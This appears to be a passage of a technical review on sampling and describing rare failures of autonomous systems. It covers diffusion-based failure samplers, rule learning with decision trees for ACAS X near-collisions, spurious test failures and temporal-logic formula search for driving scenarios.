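Here d(x) measures how far run x stays from failure, and it is zero for every failure. The ladder starts at β = 0, which gives ordinary runs. As β rises, safe runs become rarer, while the proportions among failures stay the same.

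The method moves a population of samples up the ladder. At each rung it copies samples that are closer to failure, drops some of the others, and moves each remaining sample with a few Hamiltonian steps. It also estimates the fraction of total probability that remains from one rung to the next. A failure probability of one in 100,000 then becomes a product of, say, five factors of about one tenth, each easy to estimate. A neural network reshapes the distributions so that neighbouring rungs overlap more, which makes these estimates more accurate.

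Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations. The table shows the typical relative error of the estimated failure probability, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error they report. Multilevel splitting, the main competing method, approaches failure through a series of hard thresholds.

| System | Failure probability | Random simulation | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
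|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test problem | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing controller A | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing controller B | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling was the most accurate on every problem, although an error of 48% is still large. For the racing controllers, the figures leave out any systematic error, because even two million random simulations didn't give a precise reference value.

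The mountain car's controller had been formally proven to succeed from any starting position in a given range if the car started at rest. The failures appeared when Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny initial velocity, which the proof didn't cover.

The samples also showed differences that a single probability would not. Most of the rockets' failures involved strong gusts at high and medium altitude. Rocket 2 failed about ten times as often as Rocket 1, but its failures were more alike. The two racing controllers had almost the same average score, but controller A had two distinct failure modes and controller B had one.

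The method can still lose a failure mode as it moves from one rung to the next. Suppose only one of 1,000 samples at an early rung falls in a narrow failure region, and each sample is equally likely to be copied. There is a 37% chance that the method doesn't copy that sample at all, and later rungs may never recover the mode.

### Diffusion models

The methods of Sinha and colleagues and the Hamiltonian chains both need gradients, or a second model that approximates them. Diffusion models avoid this requirement. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from examples. It can then generate new examples by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step.

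In their 2024 study, Delecki and colleagues train such a model to generate disturbance trajectories. They have no failures to train on at first, so their method, diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), works towards them:

1. Train the model on random trajectories, each labelled with how close the run came to failure.
2. Ask the model for trajectories that come closer, at various distances between the current threshold and failure.
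3. Simulate these trajectories and record how close they really came.
4. Lower the threshold so that a fixed share of the new runs, such as the worst half, falls below it.
5. Retrain the model on all runs below the threshold, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

With 100,000 simulations of the lunar lander, 67% of the trajectories that the trained model generated ended in failure, and 88% of the true failures had a generated one nearby. For the F-16, the figures were 69% and 98%. Adaptive stress testing missed nearly all the true failures in both tests. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits two bell-shaped distributions to the worst runs, found no lander failures, but 34% of the true F-16 failures had one of its samples nearby.

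This is strong evidence that the model finds the modes, but weaker evidence that it weights them correctly. A true failure counts as found if a single generated failure lies nearby, so the score hardly depends on proportions. If two modes had weights of 66% and 34% and a model generated 1,000 failures split 90 to 10, it would still score about 90%, compared with 97% for a perfect sampler. The "density" score that Delecki and colleagues also report would barely change either, because it adjusts for how crowded the true failures are in each area. The printed algorithm also doesn't correct the training data for p(x), so if the model generates too many failures of one kind in one round, the next round trains on that surplus.

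### An intersection with four kinds of failure

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to varied starting situations. A car enters an intersection from the south while another car approaches from one of four directions, and sensor noise can cause a collision. The team ran about 770 million random simulations over three weeks to measure the true failure rates. The shares in the table assume that the other car is equally likely to come from each direction.

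| Other car comes from | Failure probability | Share of all failures | True failures with a generated one nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.7% | 90% |
| East | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.6% | 78% |
| West | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5% | 43% |
| South | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2% | 80% |

In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) trained a separate model for each direction. When they tried a single model, failures from the north soon dominated its training data, and it overlooked the other directions. Separate models solve this, but only for categories that the engineer can name in advance. Even then, the model for the west missed more than half of the true failures.

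The same work shows that a sampler can become more efficient but less representative. Compressing each model from 1,000 denoising steps to one made it about 90 times faster. For the north, compression raised the model's failure rate from 0.5% to 2.3%, but the share of true failures with a generated one nearby fell from 90% to 20%.

### Commercial software and scarce data

DiFS was also the comparison method in the commercial truck tests. Warner and colleagues used it to find nine collisions in 300 evaluation runs, at a computing cost of about 52 cents each, compared with two cents for adaptive stress testing. Avoiding four of the collisions would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of, and the researchers attribute the other five to the planner. The collisions were about as probable as ordinary runs, as an engineer would hope. But nobody can check whether they were sampled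 in proportion to their probability, because random simulation found no collisions to compare them with.

Some newer methods give up correct proportions to find failures faster. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a diffusion model's density by exp(βS), where S is a score that is higher for runs that look more like failures. Unlike the ladder of Sinha and colleagues, this can favour some failures over others. If β is 2 and one failure scores a point higher than another, its frequency relative to the other rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. That is acceptable for finding failures, the method's purpose, but the samples need reweighting before they can be used to estimate how often each failure occurs.

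Sometimes there is no simulator, only records of a few real failures. *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows* (Dawson, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn a failure distribution from such records without fitting their noise too closely. The paper applies this method to the 2022 scheduling crisis at Southwest Airlines.

### How many samples are enough?

Even a perfect sampler can miss a mode by chance. If a mode holds a share w of the failure probability, n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − w)ⁿ. With two modes weighted 66 to 34, ten samples miss the smaller one 0.66¹⁰ = 1.6% of the time. A mode with a share of 1% is much easier to miss:

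| Share of failure probability | 10 samples | 100 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1.6% | almost never | almost never |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

For a 95% chance of seeing a mode that makes up a fraction w of failures, about 3/w sampled failures are needed. At the intersection, 100 failures drawn from all four directions together would include none from the west 8% of the time and none from the south 85% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one from the south would take about 1,800 failures. The nine truck collisions would miss a mode with a 10% share 39% of the time, even if they were independent and correctly weighted.

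The table is too optimistic for samples from a Markov chain, because they are not independent. A chain that switches modes once every 1,000 steps makes only about ten switches in 10,000 steps, so its estimate of the weights is rough.

Once a search finds a failure with a 0.1% share of the failure probability, an archive usually keeps it, however many common failures follow, but doesn't show how small that share is. Engineers could combine an archive with sampling by starting chains from the archived failures and then estimating each mode's probability separately.

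Missed modes also distort estimates of the total failure probability. *Importance sampling* draws runs from a distribution q that produces failures more often than p does, and weights each run by p(x)/q(x) to correct for this. Suppose a sampler always produces failures, but a mode with 34% of the failure probability appears only once in 1,000 samples on average. A batch of 100 samples contains none from that mode 90% of the time, and the estimate is then about a third too low. If the batch contains one, its large weight makes the estimate about four times the true value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare harmful outputs, calls this problem "under-coverage". *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024)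 trains its sampler with a measure that heavily penalises giving too little probability to likely failures. On four systems, its estimates were more accurate than those of random simulation and earlier importance sampling methods.

All these proportions depend on the disturbance model p(x). If the noise in the two-region example had half the standard deviation, the weights would change from 66:34 to about 93:7, even though the controller and its faults would be the same. Wang and colleagues chose their noise level to get a reasonable failure rate. Warner and colleagues used the largest errors that a sensor specification might allow, not measurements from a real sensor. Their samples therefore show how failures would be distributed under those assumptions, which may differ a good deal from how often each kind would happen on the road.

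## How can decision rules describe a group of failures?

Sampling failures or filling an archive with them produces a list of numbers for each failure. A decision rule replaces many of those lists with one readable condition. Unlike clustering algorithms, rule-learning algorithms compare failed runs with safe ones.

The best-known of these algorithms builds a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. For the system that fails if x₁ exceeds 3 or x₂ falls below −3.2, the first question could be whether x₁ is above 3. If it is, the tree predicts failure. If not, the next question is whether x₂ is below −3.2. Each end point is a *leaf*, and the answers on the way to a leaf describe the runs that land there. The description for the leaf in the x₂ region is "x₁ is at most 3 and x₂ is below −3.2". The condition on x₁ has nothing to do with the cause of these failures,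 and appears only because the question about x₁ came before the one about x₂.

The algorithm tries many questions and keeps the one that best separates failures from safe runs. A common measure of how mixed a group's outcomes are is *Gini impurity*, which equals 2p(1 − p) when a share p of the runs failed. It is 0 if all the runs had the same outcome and 0.5 if half of them failed.

### Questions about whole signals

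Ordinary decision trees work badly for signals recorded over time because they compare one number at a time with a threshold. A record of 77 signals over 50 seconds becomes 3,850 separate numbers. If a pilot responds at second 20 in one run and at second 23 in another, the response appears in different numbers, which the tree treats as unrelated.

In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (2017), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues replaced the thresholds with temporal logic expressions and called the result a *grammar-based decision tree*. A question such as "does the pilot respond at some point?" has the same answer in both runs. On recordings of eight words in Australian sign language, which people sign at different speeds, the tree identified 98.7% of the words, compared with 75.9% for an ordinary tree.

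A *grammar* is a set of rewriting rules that determines which expressions the algorithm can form. A small one might have three rules:

- A question is "eventually (condition)" or "always (condition)".
- A condition is a yes-or-no signal, a comparison, or two conditions joined by "and".
- A comparison states that a numerical signal is above or below a constant.

Let a mean that a collision advisory is active and r that the pilot is responding. Starting from "question", the grammar's rules can produce ◇(condition), then ◇(condition ∧ condition), then ◇(a ∧ r), which means that at some point the pilot is responding while an advisory is active. The grammar excludes meaningless expressions such as "a < 5", because a isn't a numerical signal.

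Even a small grammar allows too many expressions to try them all, so Lee and colleagues search with *genetic programming*, an evolutionary algorithm for expressions. It starts with random expressions and produces new ones from those that score well, using crossover, which swaps parts of two expressions, and mutation, which replaces a part with a new random one. For example, crossover can swap r in ◇(a ∧ r) with v < 5 in □(v < 5) to produce ◇(a ∧ (v < 5)) and □(r), since both parts are conditions in the grammar.

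Each expression e receives a score, and lower is better:

f(e) = w₁·I + w₂·N

I is the sum of the Gini impurities of the two groups that the question creates. N is the number of nodes in the expression's derivation tree, which records the rewriting steps, so it grows with the length of the expression. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much purity the engineer will give up for a shorter question. With weights of 1 and 0.01, a question with an impurity of 0.20 and 6 nodes scores 0.26, which is better than the 0.30 for a question with an impurity of 0.15 and 15 nodes.

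The algorithm finds the best question for all the runs, divides the runs by their answers, and repeats the search within each group. It stops when a group has only one outcome or the tree reaches a maximum depth. Each leaf that predicts failure counts as a category of failures. Categories can't overlap, because each run ends up in exactly one leaf.

### A small tree

Suppose ten simulated encounters between aircraft have these outcomes:

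| Pilot ever responds to an advisory? | Vertical rate ever above 50 ft/s? | Encounters | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| No | No | 1 | 0 |

The question ◇(a ∧ r) splits the encounters into a group of six with no near-collisions and a group of four with three, for an impurity of 0.375. The question ◇(v > 50) splits them into a group of five with three near-collisions and a group of five with none, for an impurity of 0.48. If the two questions are about equally long, the one about the pilot's response goes at the top because its impurity is lower. In the group of four, ◇(v > 50) then separates the three near-collisions from the safe encounter.

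The path to the near-collision leaf is ¬◇(a ∧ r) ∧ ◇(v > 50). Lee and colleagues translate such formulas automatically by assigning an English phrase to each grammar rule and signal. The translation here would be "it is not true that at some point the advisory is active and the pilot is responding, and at some point the vertical rate is above 50 feet per second". A person would write that the pilot never responds to an advisory and the aircraft at some point climbs very fast.

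Small changes in the data can change the tree. If one of the two encounters in the top row had ended in a near-collision, the impurity would be 0.65 for the question about the pilot and 0.32 for the one about vertical rate. A tree limited to one question would then describe the near-collisions as cases where the aircraft climbed fast instead of cases where the pilot didn't respond, and an engineer would suspect a different cause.

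### Near-collisions of a collision avoidance system

Lee and colleagues applied the method to data from stress tests of ACAS X, version 0.9.8. According to their work on adaptive stress testing, ACAS X has since become the next international standard for aircraft collision avoidance. The dataset contained 10,000 encounters between two aircraft, of which 863 ended in a near mid-air collision. Each record had 77 signals, sampled once a second for 50 seconds. The signals covered the movements of both aircraft, the pilots' commands and the system's advisories (instructions such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute").

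The team tailored the grammar to aviation. For example, it compares vertical rates only with values between −80 and 80 feet per second, and headings only with angles between −180 and 180 degrees. It can also subtract one signal from another and count how many seconds a condition holds. Each path through a tree had at most four conditions. The scores below are averages over 20 trials. In each trial, the team trained a tree on 70% of the encounters and tested it on the rest. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages, and the bottom row is a calculation for comparison.

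| Method | Accuracy | F1 score | Near-collisions caught | Safe encounters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar-based tree | 95.9% | 0.878 | 84% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary tree | 93.8% | 0.804 | 65% | 3.5% |
| Random forest (64 trees) | 92.5% | 0.613 | 16% | 0.2% |
| Calling every encounter safe | 91.4% | 0.477 | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy is almost useless here because safe encounters are so common. The random forest missed five out of six near-collisions and still had an accuracy above 92%. The F1 scores are more informative, but each one averages the score for near-collisions with the score for safe encounters, which is always high. For near-collisions alone, F1 was about 0.78 for the grammar-based tree and 0.64 for the ordinary one.

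The improvement came more from the temporal questions than from genetic programming. Generating expressions at random from the same grammar gave an F1 score of 0.877, practically the same as with genetic programming.

Near-collisions made up 8.6% of this dataset, but they are much rarer in real traffic. If one encounter in 10,000 ended in a near-collision, and the tree still flagged 3% of safe encounters, only about one flagged encounter in 360 would be a near-collision. The tree would therefore raise too many false alarms to work well as a warning system, but engineers can use it to organise failures they have already found.

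### Six categories

The tree that Lee and colleagues describe in detail has 16 leaves, six of which predict near-collisions. In an earlier version of the paper, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues print the English rules for each. Category 1 has four conditions, which amount to the following:

- At some point, the vertical rates that the two pilots command differ by at least 50 feet per second.
- The aircraft are always more than 100 feet apart in altitude.
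- At some point, both aircraft are moving in the same vertical direction while pilot 1 is not flying the intended path.
- Pilot 2 always commands a climb of more than 1 foot per second.

The second condition can hold even though a near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be within 100 feet vertically, because the team cut each record off five seconds before the closest approach. Without this cutoff, the best question would have restated the definition of a near mid-air collision.

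In these encounters, both aircraft climb at a safe vertical distance until the lower one suddenly starts climbing much faster. In one example, its vertical rate jumps at 34 seconds and the near-collision follows at 39. The simulated pilots take five seconds to respond to a first advisory, so even an instant warning would come too late. Because the upper aircraft is already climbing, it also has few ways to escape one approaching from below. Lee and colleagues consider it unlikely that "any reasonable collision avoidance system" could resolve such encounters, and add that pilots rarely manoeuvre so aggressively.

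In category 5, the aircraft cross in altitude early on and appear to be moving apart, so ACAS X withholds an advisory to avoid an unnecessary alert. The aircraft then turn back towards each other. By the time ACAS X issues an advisory and pilot 2 starts to comply, less than five seconds remain before they nearly collide. In the example, the aircraft cross at 19 seconds and nearly collide at 38.

In category 6, the two pilots receive their first advisories at different times while the aircraft are at almost the same altitude. The aircraft then cross before a pilot has responded, so an instruction that would have increased the distance between them now reduces it, and the system corrects it too late. In the example, the aircraft cross at 21 seconds and nearly collide at 39 seconds.

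These accounts are useful to an engineer, but they include details that the rules don't. The rule for category 6 requires that the commanded vertical rates always differ by less than 50 feet per second, that pilot 2 responds to an advisory at some point, and that aircraft 1 at some point receives an advisory to cross the other's altitude. It also requires that the aircraft spend at most 21 seconds within a certain 50-foot altitude limit. It has no condition about the aircraft crossing during the pilot's delay, which is the explanation. The rule for category 5 also has no condition about crossing early and turning back. People found those patterns by looking at the encounters the rules had grouped together.

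The categories also vary greatly in importance, since category 1 contains only two encounters. The scoring formula may contribute to this. Standard decision trees weight the impurity of each group by its size, but the printed formula adds the two values unweighted. Suppose 10 of 100 encounters are near-collisions. Under the printed formula, a question that isolates a single near-collision has an impurity of 0.165, while one that separates all 10 along with 10 safe encounters has 0.5. Lower impurity is better, so the first question is chosen even though it isolates only one failure. With weighting, the values are 0.164 and 0.10, so the second question is chosen instead.

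Lee and colleagues average their scores over 20 trees but describe the six categories from only one. The scores show that the method predicts near-collisions reliably, but not that a tree trained on a different sample would produce the same categories.

### Failures caused by the test

Category 1 resembles a *spurious failure*, in which the system fails because the test is invalid or unrealistic. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) uses this term and gives examples. In one, an aircraft autopilot should reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds, but fails if the test keeps the aircraft's nose pointing down. In another, a program shares out internet bandwidth between types of traffic. If a test sends more data than the connection can carry, video calls will suffer however good the program is.

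Invalid tests waste time and make the system look worse than it is. Engineers often don't know all the limits of a valid test in advance, so Jodat and colleagues learn rules for when tests fail and then ask whether each rule describes invalid tests.

Learning the rules takes many tests, and one run takes about half a minute for the autopilot and four and a half minutes for the network program. The team saves time with a *surrogate model*, a quick approximation that predicts a test's result without running it:

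1. Run random tests and give each a score, which is negative for a failure and zero or higher for a pass. If one outcome is rare, create extra tests between neighbouring examples of it and run those too.
2. Train the surrogate on these results, and measure its average error on a fifth of the data that it didn't train on.
3. Generate a new random test and predict its score.
4. If the predicted outcome would stay the same even with an error of average size, record the prediction. Otherwise run the real test, add the result to the data, and retrain the surrogate.

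With an average error of 2, a predicted score of 8 counts as a pass, because the true score is probably between 6 and 10. If the predicted score is −1, the true score could be anywhere from −3 to 1, so the method has to run the system. The method trains seven kinds of surrogate and always uses the one with the lowest error. An average error doesn't guarantee that any single prediction is right, but on 12 requirements for four fast models, where the team could check every prediction, about 1.4% of the recorded outcomes were wrong.

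An algorithm called RIPPER then learns the rules. It adds conditions to a rule until the rule excludes most passing tests, removes conditions that don't help, and then learns another rule for the failures that no rule covers yet. The table shows how well the rules predicted the results of new random tests, averaged over 16 requirements. Recall is the share of failing tests that the rules predicted would fail.

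| How the method chose tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| With surrogates | 72% | 88% |
| Near a pass-fail border found by a regression tree | 64% | 85% |
| Near a border found by logistic regression | 62% | 87% |
| Random | 57% | 83% |

The surrogates helped most with precision, though more than a quarter of the tests that the rules marked as failures still passed. The surrogates had a smaller advantage over an adapted version of Alhazen, an earlier method that repeatedly refines a decision tree by generating new tests for each leaf. On the four slow requirements, precision was 76% with surrogates and 73% with the adapted Alhazen, and recall was 85% and 83%, respectively.

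To look for spurious failures, the team kept only rules that had no exceptions in their data. They showed the seven remaining rules for the network program to an engineer with more than 25 years of experience, who agreed that all seven described an overloaded network. Six were close to known limits. The seventh was that quality drops when three classes of traffic together use more than 75% of their combined maximum. The engineer hadn't known this limit, and an inspection of the source code confirmed that the program gives these three classes priority over the others.

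For the autopilot, Jodat and colleagues compared 56 rules with the aircraft's handbook. They confirmed that 47 describe spurious failures, including one in which the nose points down and the throttle is almost closed for the first 300 seconds. The other nine could describe more spurious failures or real faults.

The traffic limit is the strongest result, because the expert learned something new from the rule and the code supported it. The approval of the other six rules is weaker evidence, because only one expert judged them, and they were all plausible, with no false rules mixed in. A rule with no observed exceptions may still have some. If 30 tests match a rule and all of them fail, up to about 10% of matching tests could still pass.

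An engineer who discards every test that matches a rule could miss a real fault, as the nine undecided rules show. Even a confirmed spurious failure may deserve attention. For example, Jodat and colleagues suggest that the nose-down rule could become a safeguard against pilot error.

### Separate rules or one tree

Jodat and colleagues chose RIPPER over a decision tree because separate rules are shorter. With the settings used in the Alhazen comparison, trees produced 40% more rules than RIPPER, with 10% more conditions.

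Suppose a system fails either when A and B are both true or when C and D are both true. Two rules describe these failures completely. A decision tree that starts with A has to test C and D twice, once for runs where A is false and once for runs where A is true but B is false. The tree therefore has three failing leaves, and an engineer who treats each leaf as a failure mode would count three modes instead of two.

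Separate rules can overlap, so a run can match several of them. They also don't always predict better than a tree. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) compared four learning algorithms on 13 requirements for vehicle controllers. An M5 model tree, which has a small formula at each leaf, averaged 90% accuracy, while the results of RIPPER, a rule learner, varied widely across requirements.

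### Rules for learned controllers

ACAS X, the autopilot and the network program are not neural networks that steer using camera images. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) presents a tool called STARLA and reports an early test on learned controllers. In one task, a trained agent balances a pole on a cart by moving the cart left and right, and a run fails if the cart leaves the track. Decision trees described these failures with a median precision of 98.75% and recall of 98.9%.

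Those numbers are too optimistic for two reasons. First, the data contained equal numbers of failed and safe runs. If a controller failed once in a thousand runs and the trees' error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 7%. Second, the failed runs came from STARLA's search, while the safe ones were ordinary random runs. A tree could therefore score well partly by recognising which runs the search had produced.

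The rules were also hard to read. One predicts failure if a run includes abstract states 12 and 23 but not state 5. Each abstract state is a group of situations in which the agent expects similar future rewards. To interpret the rule, the researchers had to look up the typical cart position and pole angle in each group. In states 12 and 23, the cart is near the right edge and the pole leans strongly to the right. In state 5, the cart still has room to recover. By the time the rule applies, the agent can keep the pole up only by driving off the track, so the rule identifies when failure becomes unavoidable, which is after the mistake that put the cart there.

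In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a far more complex controller, InterFuser, a neural network that drives a simulated car using cameras and laser sensors. They retrained it on new data and searched for situations in which the old and new versions behaved differently. To judge whether a difference mattered for safety, they measured how badly each version broke rules about how the car's behaviour should change when the scene changes.

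They described the differences with RuleFit, an algorithm that turns the paths in many decision trees into rules and keeps a small set that together predict the result. Each rule has a weight, and the prediction for a situation is a sum that includes the weights of all the rules the situation matches.

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 29 | 2.1 | 0.71 |
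| Random forest | 1,010 | 3.9 | 0.68 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 2,010 | 4.1 | 0.67 |

Using the short list loses little accuracy, but none of the methods predicts very well. The difference between versions averaged about 1.35 in the cases the search found, after excluding negligible ones, so an error of 0.71 is large.

According to one rule, the new version does worse when the car is moving slowly and a pedestrian on the left is extremely close. According to another, it does better when the car is moving slowly in very dark conditions. Four industry experts rated ten rules 4.0 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.8 for usefulness in choosing what to test, but they didn't assess whether the rules were true. Yousefizadeh and colleagues present the rules as starting points for investigation, not as diagnoses.

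The rules can also overlap, unlike the leaves of a tree. A slow car in the dark with a pedestrian on its left matches both example rules, and their weights partly cancel.

Threshold rules describe rectangular regions, so they suit controllers whose failures form such regions. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports "block-shaped" clusters of failures in three environments. The pattern appeared with several training algorithms, which suggests it depends more on the task than on the agent. However, the testing method concentrated on regions that people chose in advance and was especially good at finding block-shaped failures, so it may have missed other shapes.

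### Symptoms and causes

A rule can predict failures well without containing their cause. Lee and colleagues prevented the most obvious case by removing the last seconds of each encounter, but their tree still tested whether the aircraft came within 100 feet of each other's altitude earlier on. This condition is half the definition of a near-collision, and it describes how the encounter developed more than why it developed that way.

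Ghazal and colleagues try to get closer to causes by changing the inputs of a failed test and rerunning it in the simulator until it passes. They then learn a rule that describes the inputs of the repaired tests. Their best combination of methods repaired an average of 82% of failed tests across three systems.

Even so, a rule from repaired tests can include irrelevant conditions. In their main example, a car's engine exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute within the first 10 seconds. The rule for avoiding this has three conditions:

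- The throttle is at most 54.5 during the first 7.1 seconds.
- The brake is at least 212.3 between 16.7 and 33.3 seconds.
- The throttle is at most 59.3 between 35.7 and 42.5 seconds.

Only the early throttle limit can have prevented the failure, because the other two conditions apply after the 10 seconds. The successful simulation shows that the three changes work together, but not that each one is necessary. Ghazal and colleagues check this by undoing the changes to one input at a time.

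*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) describes a method that learns rules from trained policies and makes the policies follow them. It counts a decision as weak if enforcing a rule improves performance. Rules based on knowledge of the task revealed weaknesses, but so did random rules of similar length with similar values. An improvement therefore shows that the policy could have done better, but not that the rule explains what was wrong.

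### What a grammar can't express

A learning algorithm can only find rules that its grammar or list of features allows. For example, the three-class traffic limit depends on a sum, and Jodat and colleagues found it only because they had included sums of traffic classes as features. With thresholds on each class separately, the algorithm would have had to approximate one diagonal border with many small rectangles. The researchers included sums because they knew that traffic adds up, but an engineer who doesn't suspect the right combination may never find it.

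A richer grammar allows more kinds of rules, but it makes the search harder and increases the chance that a complicated rule will fit the data by accident. The length penalty in Lee and colleagues' formula reduces this risk, but it can also remove a condition that matters only in a few rare failures.

The main limitation of the ACAS X grammar was that it couldn't express the time between events. "Eventually" and "always" apply to the whole record, so a rule can specify that an advisory was active and that the aircraft crossed in altitude, but not that they crossed within five seconds of the advisory. The pilot's five-second delay is central to categories 1, 5 and 6. Lee and colleagues suggest using a logic with time limits to find patterns that depend on timing.

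## How can a temporal logic formula describe a failure mode?

Signal temporal logic (STL) formulas can express the timing that the ACAS X grammar couldn't, because their operators take time intervals. Engineers can either search for a formula such that the system fails whenever the disturbances satisfy it, or learn one from recorded runs already labeled "passed" or "failed".

### Searching for the formula itself

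Adaptive stress testing proposes a disturbance trajectory, simulates it and scores the result. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a formula φ about the disturbances instead. They simulate several trajectories that satisfy φ and give the formula their average score:

maximise over φ: E[p(x) · 1(x ∈ E)], with x drawn from p(x | x satisfies φ)

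The term 1(x ∈ E) equals 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. A formula therefore scores well if the trajectories that satisfy it usually cause a failure and are fairly probable.

The search uses genetic programming, like the grammar-based trees of Lee and colleagues. It keeps a population of 1,000 formulas and runs for 30 generations. Each formula in a new generation is a copy of a good one with probability 0.3, a mixture of two with probability 0.3, or a mutation with probability 0.4. The grammar contains "and", "or", "not", "always" and "eventually", and lets formulas compare disturbances with constants using ≤, ≥ or =.

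### From a formula to trajectories

Scoring a formula requires trajectories that satisfy it. Drawing random trajectories and keeping the ones that match can take far too long. One formula in the experiments requires two rare accelerations in a row, each with probability one in a thousand, so only one random trajectory in a million would match.

Corso and Kochenderfer instead turn the formula into limits on individual disturbances and sample within those limits. They start from the requirement that the whole formula is true and work inwards, restricting as little as possible at each step. Suppose a simulation has one time step per second, from 0 to 4. Let a be a pedestrian's acceleration and n the error in the pedestrian's measured position, and take the formula

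◇[1,3](a > 1) ∧ ¬◇[0,2](n > 0.5)

It means that the acceleration exceeds 1 at some point between seconds 1 and 3, and that the error never exceeds 0.5 between seconds 0 and 2. The conversion works like this:

1. An "and" is true only if both parts are true, so both parts must hold.
2. An "eventually" is true if its condition holds at one moment. The algorithm picks one of seconds 1, 2 and 3 at random, say 2, and requires a > 1 there.
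3. A "not" is true only if the part inside it is false, so ◇[0,2](n > 0.5) must be false.
4. An "eventually" is false only if its condition fails at every moment in the interval, so n must be at most 0.5 at seconds 0, 1 and 2.

| Second | Acceleration a | Position error n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | free | at most 0.5 |
| 1 | free | at most 0.5 |
| 2 | above 1 | at most 0.5 |
| 3 | free | free |
| 4 | free | free |

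A trajectory with a > 1 at all three moments also satisfies the formula, but requiring this would exclude most of the trajectories that match. The next trajectory may accelerate at second 1 or 3 instead.

The algorithm then draws each disturbance from its usual distribution, cut off at the limits. This is simple if the disturbances are independent, but in the crosswalk test the pedestrian's acceleration follows a *Gaussian process*, a probability model in which values close together in time tend to be similar. If a formula sets the acceleration to 1 at some moment, the expected acceleration is 0.88 one time step (0.2 seconds) later and 0.04 after one second. The sampler has to preserve these correlations, which existing methods can do efficiently under simple upper and lower limits.

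Picking among the options at random can distort the score. Suppose a formula requires that the other car either toggles its turn signal, with probability 0.001, or slows down moderately, with probability 0.01. If the algorithm picks each option half the time, half of the samples contain the signal, but in reality only one matching trajectory in 11 would. If the signal always caused a failure and the slowdown never did, the measured failure rate would be 50%, but the formula's true precision would be 9%. The formulas published for the experiments don't have this problem, because they either contain no choice or offer two equally probable options.

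### Three left turns

The first test scenario is a left turn across oncoming traffic. The car under test follows the Intelligent Driver Model, with extra rules for the intersection that predict the other car's behaviour from its turn signal and the right of way. At each 0.18-second time step, the other car behaves normally (probability 0.976), speeds up or slows down moderately (0.01 each), speeds up or slows down sharply (0.001 each), toggles its turn signal (0.001), or changes whether it plans to turn (0.001).

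Corso and Kochenderfer ran the search from three starting situations. They then drew 500 trajectories from the best formula in each.

| Other car at the start | What the tested car normally does | Best formula | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 m away, 10 m/s | Turns before the other car arrives | □[0,0.36] (sharp speed-up) | 96.8% |
| 29 m away, 20 m/s | Waits, then turns | □[0,0] (toggles signal) | 99.4% |
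| 43 m away, 29 m/s | Waits, then turns | □[0,0.36] (toggles signal or slows sharply) | 16.4% |

Importance sampling, the comparison method, chose all seven actions equally often to make failures more common. It produced a failure in 0.8% of runs in the first situation and 0.18% in the third. Its failures were also much less plausible, because six of every seven time steps contained unusual actions, most of them irrelevant to the crash. A formula restricts only one or two steps, and the other steps follow the normal model.

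These failure rates don't include the simulations needed to find the formula. Scoring 1,000 formulas in each of 30 generations takes at least 30,000 simulations, and importance sampling with a success rate of 0.8% would find about 240 failures in that many runs. The formula is therefore less useful for collecting crashes than it appears from the table, and its main benefit is that it describes the failures.

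The turn-signal formula is the most useful of the three because it points directly to a wrong assumption in the planner, that a car with its signal on will turn. In the failure it describes, the other car switches on its signal at the start but drives straight on. The tested car, expecting it to turn, begins its own left turn, and the two collide.

The formula for the first situation needs more interpretation. Corso and Kochenderfer say the tested car crashed because it didn't predict such a significant speed-up. But an extra 3 metres per second squared for 0.36 seconds adds only about 1.1 metres per second, which carries the other car about 2 metres further by the time of the collision. If 2 metres is the difference between a crash and a miss, the tested car may be accepting gaps that are too small, which is a different fault from poor prediction. A reader wouldn't infer that fault from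 the words "sharp speed-up".

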